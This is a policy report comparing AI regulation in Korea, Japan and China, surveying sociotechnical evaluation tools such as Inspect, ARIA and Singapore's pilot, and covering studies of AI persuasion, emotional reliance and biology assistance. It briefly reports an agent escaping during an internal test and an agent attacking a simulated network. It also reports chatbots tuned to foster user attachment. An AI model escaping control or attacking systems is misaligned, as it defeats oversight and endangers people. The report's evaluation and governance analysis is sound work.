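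Choi Dae-seon, who runs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said at a government seminar on 1 October that neither the high-impact category nor a compute threshold could adequately manage frontier models, whose uses are so broad and unpredictable, according to *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (서, 2026). The American think tank ITIF also rejects the compute threshold, but it wants lighter rules. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes that the institute instead test AI already in use in sensitive sectors, monitor failures and publish what it finds.

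ITIF's plan would give officials evidence of real harm, which a count of training operations cannot provide. But testing only after release would be too late if an open-weight model has dangerous abilities. It makes more sense to use a capability test to select models for early scrutiny, and also to monitor models once they are in use.

Companies mostly complain that the law is vague and burdensome. The American technology trade association CCIA (2025) objected that the term "AI business" was too broad and left developers and the firms using their models unsure who had to do what. ITIF also called the assessments and paperwork for high-impact AI too heavy. At the October seminar, Kim Sung-hoon, head of the Korean developer Upstage, warned that slowing down at home would lock in foreign companies' lead.

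The government has responded to industry by keeping the rules light and helping companies follow them. It runs a help desk, and in the draft decree it promised money for certification and impact assessments. The draft also let a firm that uses another company's AI rely on the developer's work to meet some duties for high-impact AI, and accepted equivalent measures taken under other laws. These steps address part of CCIA's complaint.

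The government tells those who want more that the Act is a beginning. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, said it "passed because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." That is a fair defence of a first law, but a weaker defence of setting the fine too low to worry any company the safety duties are meant for.

Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. This could cover a dangerous model regardless of its training compute, much as the European Commission's power of designation does. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what their AI agents may do. A third would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact category. Other bills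 would ease or clarify the labelling rules. The amendments that had taken effect by 3 August came into force on 21 July and mainly strengthened support for AI, for example in the public sector, according to *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (이, 2026).

Japan chose a law without penalties that relies on companies to cooperate with government policy. The Government of Japan's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), an act to promote AI research and use, has chapters on general principles, basic policies, a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters. In 2026, while Korea's safety duties covered no known model and its fines were on hold, a frontier developer would have noticed little difference between the two countries. But Korea's government can end the grace period and lower the compute threshold on its own, while Japan's would need a new law to fine anyone.

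## China: tests and registration before release

China appears to put more AI services through a test before release than any other country. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national registration, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. But the test mainly checks whether a service produces forbidden or harmful content and has little to do with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

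### Which services have to register

China's basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven central government bodies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The rules set no compute threshold, so they can cover even a start-up's small chatbot. They do not cover models of any size that a company uses only internally, or research and development whose results the public cannot use.

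Registration is compulsory for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning that they could influence what people think or move them to act together. That phrase is loose enough to cover most chatbots. A provider goes through these steps:

1. It carries out a security assessment of the service.
2. It applies through the local office of the internet regulator. A service normally needs a national filing, but an app that only calls a model already on the national list can register locally, and 955 apps and features had done so by the end of October.
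3. Once the app is live, the provider must show the name of the model and its filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

Officials can later inspect the service, and the provider must then explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help.

The measures do not explicitly require a provider to wait for the regulator's approval. According to *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), officials turned the filing duty into a licensing requirement in practice when they began to withhold registration until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". The measures set no deadline for a decision and no procedure for appealing against one.

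### Services without a registration

The internet regulator may take down an unregistered service during an enforcement sweep, particularly if the service has many users or produces illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). App stores must check that a service complies before they list it, which stops many unregistered apps from reaching users. AI companions that imitate people must be assessed when they reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users.

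The interim measures set no fines. They refer to penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and if the provider refuses or the case is serious, officials can suspend the service. Criminal charges are also possible. Chambers mentions that prosecutors charged the founder of a service called Alien Chat over pornographic content that the AI generated.

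The regulator can have services based abroad blocked, but foreign companies can also register. Apple, for example, has completed the filing for Apple Intelligence on its tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed alongside Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### What the national standard requires

The interim measures do not specify how to carry out the security assessment. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei helped to draft the new standard, which applies to their own services.

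The standard is officially "recommended", but according to its introduction it supports the registration process. Companies that must register before launch therefore have a strong reason to follow it.

The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all of them, and updates it at least once a month.

| Group | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
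|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
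| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in fields such as medical information | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870.

Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health.

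The assessment then has three pass marks.

- **Content.** People check the answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions from the main bank, and software such as a classifier checks at least 1,000 as well. In both checks, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- **Necessary refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of at least 300 questions from the first refusal bank.
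- **Unnecessary refusals.** It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of at least 300 from the second.

The 90 per cent mark is in the main text of the standard. The two refusal rates are only in an appendix of reference methods, which gives them less formal weight.

Providers must also examine their training data. They may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content is illegal or harmful, and they must manually check at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

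### How many failures still pass

If a company tests a chatbot with the smallest permitted samples, the chatbot can pass with a listed risk in up to 100 of the 1,000 content answers. It can also answer up to 15 of the 300 questions that it should refuse, and refuse up to 15 of the 300 that it should answer, and still pass.

Because the bank deliberately covers risky subjects, this does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations would go wrong. The standard also defines the model's content as its output before any further processing, so a company can add filters that catch some failures before users see them.

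A bigger weakness is that the 90 per cent pass mark applies to all 31 types of risk together. If the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them are about one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of those 50. The chatbot could get all 25 wrong and still pass with about 75 other failures. It could even fail completely on three such risks, such as discrimination by ethnicity, gender and age, if it did well on everything else. A separate pass mark for each type of risk would prevent this with little extra work, although the samples for the smaller categories would need to grow.

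An average also suits some harms much better than others. The damage from a chatbot's occasional insulting answers depends roughly on how often they happen, but one answer in 1,000 that gives working instructions for a biological weapon is too many.

### What the test covers well and what it misses

The method works best for political content, discrimination and other harms that a person can recognise by reading an answer. The standard also gives ordinary users protections that the American state laws on frontier models do not. For example, services suitable for children must let guardians limit how long children use them, and users must have an easy way to stop a company from training on what they type.

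None of the 31 types concerns a model's ability to develop weapons, hack a network or evade human control. Some dangerous answers would still fail for other reasons, for example because they promote terrorism or endanger someone's health. But a test of single answers cannot show what an AI agent could do with tools over several hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it attacked the British institute's simulated network.

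The exemption for research leaves another gap. If an agent escaped during a company's internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, the interim measures would not cover that test unless the company had already offered the service to the public. A company that only published a model's weights, without running a service, could also argue that the measures do not apply to it. This matters more in China than elsewhere because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

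It is also unclear how carefully companies follow the standard. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated it, doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced while Chinese developers compete so fiercely. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) adds that the standards body has become less open and often delays publication.

### Newer frameworks and standards

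Chinese officials and experts have given more attention to frontier risks in documents outside the registration test. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and carries no penalties. Its first two versions date from September 2024 and September 2025. The second covers the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the spread of open models, and loss of control, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, lists a third version in September 2026. In the same month, the newsletter reported that China's AI regulator had warned about loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

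The standards committee now has a working group on AI safety, and a major state-backed testing body has extended its benchmark to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The committee has also made AI agent safety one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report that proposes eight standards for agents, including one on security testing. The report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, but also suggests limits on what an agent may do by itself and ways for people to intervene.

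Other documents show less urgency. In a report covered by Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape human control but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law's new clause on AI adds no legal requirements, and that guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

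### China's counterpart to a safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025 with an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main purpose was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test frontier models itself.

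The association is a coalition of existing organisations, and its Chinese name includes the word for "network". Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. All three evaluate models, and some of their tests cover catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

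The association's relationship to the regulators is also unclear. Its leaders, who include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, say they have government support, and Singer and colleagues find this credible. But the association has no formal role in registration. A company that wants to launch a chatbot deals with the internet regulator, and the association cannot delay or stop the launch.

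Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written after the American executive order of June 2026, lists the association among many Chinese bodies with an interest in AI, from the internet regulator to the army. It concludes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. China's problem is therefore almost the reverse of Britain's. Its regulator can keep a service off the market but mainly tests content, while the experts most concerned about dangerous capabilities have no power over releases.

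Singer and colleagues think the association may matter most for the influence it gives its members. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the association hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety in Shanghai in 2025, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about weapons misuse.

### Plans for a national AI law

China still has no national law specifically on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

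On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, said the government plans safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Developers and operators would have to manage risks more actively and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. To reduce the burden, companies would get transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes, in which they can try out products under supervision. Officials would also review the rules regularly and revise outdated ones.

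Life-cycle standards could close the gap for internal testing if they apply before a company offers a service to the public. A duty to disclose incidents could also help. But Wang gave no text, date or penalties in the announcement, and did not say whether developers would have to test for dangerous capabilities.

Chinese experts have already suggested such tests. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Contributors to the report came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and other companies, but it does not represent any institution's official position.

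### Testing at scale, and censorship

The registration figures are good evidence that a country can require a test before release without halting its AI industry. The national list had 748 services at the end of 2025, 446 of them added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It grew by another 497 in the first ten months of 2026, a rate of about 600 a year. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the American leaders.

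The figures are less useful for judging tests for catastrophic risks, which take far more work. If a person needs two minutes to judge each answer, the 1,600 answers in the smallest permitted manual test would take about 53 hours, so 18 full-time people could check 600 services a year. A team of 12 working on one frontier model for 45 days, as in the earlier American example, would need about 3,100 hours, or 58 times as many. The Chinese regulator also lists only the services that register successfully. Without the number of rejections, withdrawn applications and months of waiting, outsiders cannot tell how much the system burdens companies or how many bad products it stops.

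The censorship objection is serious because political control is part of the test. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, argues that the regulator's standards apply the label "AI safety" to practices that fit the Communist Party's control of information. Several of the listed risks, such as "harming the national image", are vague enough to cover ordinary criticism of the government. The limit on unnecessary refusals, which might look like a protection for free speech, keeps chatbots from refusing to discuss Chinese politics at all. In practice it also pushes companies to train models to give acceptable answers on these subjects, which may influence users more than silence would.

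China is weak evidence for the warning Loesel draws from it against licensing in the United States, that a government which begins by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons could later demand particular political views. The duty to uphold socialist values was in China's interim measures from the beginning, and the state already controlled the media before chatbots existed. On his account, though, officials did turn a registration duty into a power of approval without a new law. A democratic government could do the same if its statute left the criteria and procedure equally open.

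## Tools that measure effects on people and society

China's registration test checks whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable, but not what people do after reading them. To measure that, evaluators have to study the users as well as the model, which is called sociotechnical evaluation. Public bodies in the United States, Britain and Singapore now run or fund such work.

### Three layers of evaluation

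In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide evaluation into three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. They argue that testing the model alone cannot show whether it is safe, because a capability causes harm only in some contexts. For example, whether a chatbot's medical advice causes harm depends partly on who uses it and how.

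- **Capability.** Evaluators give the chatbot several hundred written cases, and doctors mark its answers. It might name the right condition 95 per cent of the time.
- **Human interaction.** Volunteers describe symptoms in their own words. They may leave out the detail that matters, misunderstand the answer or ignore it. Researchers can give some of them the chatbot and others a search engine, at random, and compare how many choose the right kind of care.
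- **Systemic impact.** Once millions of people use the chatbot, researchers can study whether emergency departments get busier, whether people who struggle to see a doctor are better off, and whether speakers of some languages get worse advice.

A harm too rare to detect in a small trial can still be important across a country. Suppose one person in 1,000 wrongly puts off urgent care when using a search engine, and using a chatbot instead raises that to two. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If ten million people relied on the chatbot for such decisions, it would cause 10,000 extra delays.

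Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the existing safety evaluations in October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities. They counted 83 evaluations of harms such as stereotyping, but few that measured AI's effects on people's autonomy, the economy or the environment.

### Inspect, software for the capability layer

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its free evaluation software, in May 2024. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for presenting them to the model, and a scoring method. For the medical chatbot, the tasks would be the written cases, and the scorer could compare each answer with a doctor-approved one. Inspect can also give a model tools such as a web browser, run the model's code in an isolated environment, and record each step so that others can check the result.

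Outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, have adopted Inspect, and contributors maintain a public collection of ready-made tests for it. Shared software makes it easier for two organisations to run the same test in the same way. Like the institute's cyber tests, Inspect is mainly used to measure the capability layer. It does not collect data on what happens to people who use AI, so researchers need experiments with people, surveys and public records to study the other layers.

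### ARIA, the American pilot

NIST designed a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to observe what happens when people use AI. Five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. The applications had to plan a trip, plan a meal, or discuss a television series without giving away the plot. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes three kinds of test:

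1. In model testing, evaluators send a fixed list of prompts to confirm what the application can do.
2. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules.
3. In field testing, people use it normally, which can reveal benefits as well as harms. They then fill in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, for instance by marking whether an application had broken a rule. NIST combined labels and questionnaire answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse. An application's overall score is the highest of its scores on the three kinds of test. NIST (2025) published these examples in November 2025:

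| | Trip planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner's overall score came entirely from model testing, which used just eight prompts for this task, including requests for recipes suitable for a nut allergy or coeliac disease. Ordinary users were much happier with it. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests that users may have missed faults that the annotators saw, that the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts may not resemble real use. The first explanation would be the most worrying for medical advice, because a patient can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

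The pilot was small, with user ratings for the three examples coming from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Greenberg and colleagues say the scores should not be used to rank models because they do not yet include a measure of uncertainty. The field questionnaire also asked people how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but the answers cannot show what they later did. ARIA therefore covers the capability layer and part of the human layer. NIST has said the programme might later examine broader effects, such as those on the workforce.

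The pilot also helped to find skilled testers. A public red-teaming exercise in October 2024, described in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), drew its testers from the 30 people who had scored highest in ARIA. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but results from such skilled testers cannot show how often ordinary users would encounter problems.

### Singapore's tests of working applications

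Singapore concentrates on products that organisations already use or are about to launch. Its AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the media and technology regulator IMDA, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes rules that required an outside firm to run technical tests on the complete application. Checking a company's paperwork was not enough. Testing the whole application matters because a hospital's chatbot might use a good model but retrieve the wrong patient's record. Hospitals will also tolerate fewer invented facts than a company's internal help desk would.

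The organisers found that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. The pilot also contributed to a "starter kit" of voluntary guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists four risks covered by the draft kit: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. The foundation planned to build these lessons into its open-source testing toolkit, which includes the Moonshot software.

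A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and was still running in May 2026, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). IMDA reports that Singapore has also worked with Japan on testing models in different languages.

These tests are closer to daily life than general tests of models, but they still mostly measure what an application produces, not whether its users end up healthier or better informed. Because the organisations volunteered, the pilot cannot show how reliable such products usually are.

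### Political persuasion

The UK institute has helped run some of the largest experiments on how AI changes people's views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

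A typical set-up moved people by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them by 15.9. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Instructing the model to give facts and evidence worked much better, but made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of one GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

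One result matters for laws that rely on compute thresholds. A small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, was at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o when software picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. Training the small model took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. However, the software that picked the replies was a specially trained version of GPT-4o, so the result does not quite mean that anyone with a laptop can do the same.

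The institute paid for a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

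Speed and volume seem to explain most of the gap between the AI and the debaters. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. AI also outdid professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

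Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after a single conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could not detect any remaining effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new donation. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up, which matters because many people talk to chatbots every day.

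### Emotional reliance

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied the effects of repeated conversations with AI. The researchers, most from Oxford University or the UK institute, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had only one conversation.

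The researchers directly changed the model's internal activity to create five versions of the AI, from cold and formal to very warm, that differed in how much they tried to form a relationship. Versions that sought a relationship were more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but this advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Participants' sadness at ending the conversations still grew over the month and was about 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' mental or social health.

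Random assignment is the main strength of this design. Fang, Liu and colleagues also ran a four-week trial, with 981 people (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They found that people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the other way around.

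The British trial tested five versions of only one model, Llama 3.1-70B, and relied mainly on participants' own ratings. It included no children, although some of the most serious allegations against chatbot companies concern young users. A trial of this size could also easily miss severe dependence if only one user in several thousand develops it.

Surveys can show how many people might be affected. Before the trial, a third of the 2,028 participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily. The UK institute has also helped fund an Oxford Internet Institute survey of 2,000 British adults, which asked how often they use chatbots and how much they trust them. Such figures belong to the systemic layer, but they cannot establish what effects the chatbots had.

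### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models now do very well on written biology tests, raising the fear that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this possibility with harmless materials. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks, three of which formed the core of the work needed to produce a virus.

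In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group. Of the AI users, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others, but chance could explain that difference. AI users also tended to get further through each task before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small to rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Only nine people finished in total, so the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a reduction in success, to 2.62.

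Three private organisations funded the trial: the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum is an industry body that leading AI companies set up, and its members would benefit from a reassuring result. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Several features protect the result from the funders' influence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the funders had no authority over the design.

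### Does a test measure the harm it names?

Evaluators often use a harmless substitute for a dangerous act. In ARIA, television spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and unsuitable recipes stood in for risks such as harmful bias. These substitutes let volunteers test the applications safely, but the results may not predict the real harm. If a developer trained a model thoroughly to withhold weapon instructions but hardly at all to withhold spoilers, its spoiler score would reveal little about how it handles requests for weapon instructions.

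Even the substitute measure, whether an application broke a rule, can be hard to judge. In the first round of ARIA labels, annotators were asked this 741 times, and 111 times they answered that they could not tell. A legal limit based on such labels would invite disputes over borderline conversations.

The persuasion studies measure changes in stated opinion, but the harm people usually fear is a change in how someone votes. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. The donation experiment partly addresses this concern because it involved real money, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing one's vote.

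A study's results may also not hold outside the study. Participants in the persuasion studies were paid to discuss politics with a stranger. At home they might close the window after one message, or they might trust a chatbot more after using it for months, so the studies could overstate or understate the effect. In the biology trial, participants could not message anyone for help, as a determined person could, but they also did not have to obtain equipment or set up a laboratory.

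### Usage data, consent and time

AI companies hold the best evidence of how people use chatbots every day. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how many people ask a chatbot about chest pain, how often it tells them to call an ambulance, or whether a new version has made the advice worse. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, and legislators could create a similar right for chatbots. Conversation records would still not show whether people called the ambulance. To find out, researchers would have to link the conversations to medical records, which requires consent or a specific legal basis.

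Privacy also limits how far others can check a published result. The UK institute released 24 example conversations from its 2026 persuasion study but withheld the rest for two good reasons. The conversations often contain personal data, and they could help someone train a more persuasive model. The researchers did publish their data and code, so others can repeat the statistical analysis, but not the original classification of what each persuader said. NIST planned to release anonymised conversations from ARIA, which is easier because people discussed less sensitive topics, such as holidays and food.

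People who agree to take part in a trial may differ from those most at risk. Researchers also cannot ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot they expect to do harm. In such cases, regulators may have to rely on incident reports, court evidence and comparisons before and after a product changes, although these are worse than a trial at separating cause from coincidence.

These studies also take longer than the time between model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the biology trial, which ended in August 2025, and newer models were on sale by the time the results appeared in February 2026. The reliance trial, published in December 2025, used a model from July 2024. A regulator that waited for a four-week trial, its analysis and a six-month follow-up would often be judging a model that most people no longer used.

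### Proposed remedies

Some remedies would make each study more informative. Hong and colleagues recommend recording each step a novice completes, because a pass-or-fail result hides help that gets a novice only part of the way. They also recommend larger pilot studies, which would have shown how hard the tasks were before the main trial began. NIST plans to add measures of uncertainty to ARIA's scores. It also plans to match questions to risks when it designs the test, rather than afterwards as it did in the pilot.

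Another remedy is to test models on hidden data, so that developers can't train them on the answers. NIST started a separate voluntary programme that takes this approach in summer 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warned against drawing strong conclusions from early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. The programme tests models without users, so it improves evaluation only at the capability layer.

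The most promising way to save time is to run a slow trial once and use it to calibrate a quick test. Kirk and colleagues took a step towards this by having another AI model rate how strongly 100 models sought a relationship with the user, then placing those models on the scale from their trial. The typical model released in 2025 fell about a quarter of the way from neutral to the warmest version in the trial. If the link between these ratings and users' attachment holds for other models, an evaluator could estimate in a day how much attachment a new chatbot might cause.

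Persuasion research offers a similar shortcut in counting checkable claims, which is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of these claims per conversation explained 89 per cent of the differences in average persuasive effect.

Medical researchers also use such shortcuts, such as measuring blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, and have learned that they can mislead. A future model might persuade through friendship and make very few factual claims. A developer facing a legal limit could also reduce the number of claims a model makes without making it less persuasive. Evaluators would therefore need to repeat the full trial from time to time, especially when a new model behaves differently from those used for calibration.

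### What a law would need

Before a regulator could fine a developer or withdraw a chatbot on the basis of such a measure, several things would have to be in place. For the medical chatbot, they might be:

- **A defined harm and a comparison.** The rule could ask whether people choose the wrong kind of care more often with the chatbot than with a search engine.
- **Evidence from ordinary use.** Someone would have to show that people who do badly in the test also tend to do badly at home.
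- **Repeatable results.** Separate laboratories should reach similar answers and state their margin of error, so that a company does not fail by bad luck.
- **A limit with a reason behind it.** Legislators would have to decide how much harm to accept in return for helping people who cannot easily see a doctor.
- **Access.** The regulator would need the model and usage data, with rules that protect patients.
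- **A timetable.** The result has to arrive while people still use the model, and the law should say which updates require a new test.

None of the measures described above meets all of these conditions. NIST did not design ARIA for oversight or certification, according to its *ARIA Program Overview*. The persuasion experiments come closest on repeatability, because they have large samples and consistent results across several studies, but there is no agreed limit on how persuasive a chatbot may be. A limit would also be hard to justify without considering content, because a chatbot can use the same skill to talk someone into a conspiracy theory or out of one.

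No major AI law appears to set a limit on a measured effect on users or society. The EU comes closest, with a Code of Practice that requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and an AI Act that bans some manipulative systems that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. But neither specifies which experiment to run or what result would be unacceptable. China's standard sets pass marks, but for a chatbot's answers rather than their effects on people. The American state laws leave the choice of tests largely to developers.

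Medical device law can require clinical evidence for software that a company sells to diagnose disease. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside those rules because its developer does not market it for diagnosis, even if millions of people use it that way. A law could close this gap by basing the developer's duties on actual use. Once many people were asking a chatbot for medical advice, its developer would have to give approved researchers access to usage data and cooperate with a trial. This duty would be workable now because it does not require an agreed pass mark, and the results would help legislators decide whether to set one.

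## Who should pay for evaluation, and how much

Large experiments on how AI affects people cost far more than testing a model on a fixed list of prompts, and no major law requires developers to pay for them. Governments partly fund these experiments and tests for dangerous capabilities, but they spend very little on this work compared with what developers spend on AI.

### What governments spend now

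The British institute is much better funded than its counterparts. DSIT, the government department that houses it, allocated it £66 million for 2025–26 and plans £60 million for each of the following four years. Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026, as part of the package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If ministers spread the new money over the same four years, the institute's yearly budget would rise by half, to £90 million.

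Its American counterpart, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts CAISI's total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, more than the $20 million a year in the House bill on CAISI.

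| Body | Public money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, 2026–27 to 2029–30, before the extra £120 million | Testing, research and grants |
| US CAISI | About $15 million, 2026 | Testing, standards and work with industry |
| European Commission | About €9 million, 2025 tender | Outside contractors for safety evaluation, but not the AI Office's own staff |
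| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 | The institute and academic research |
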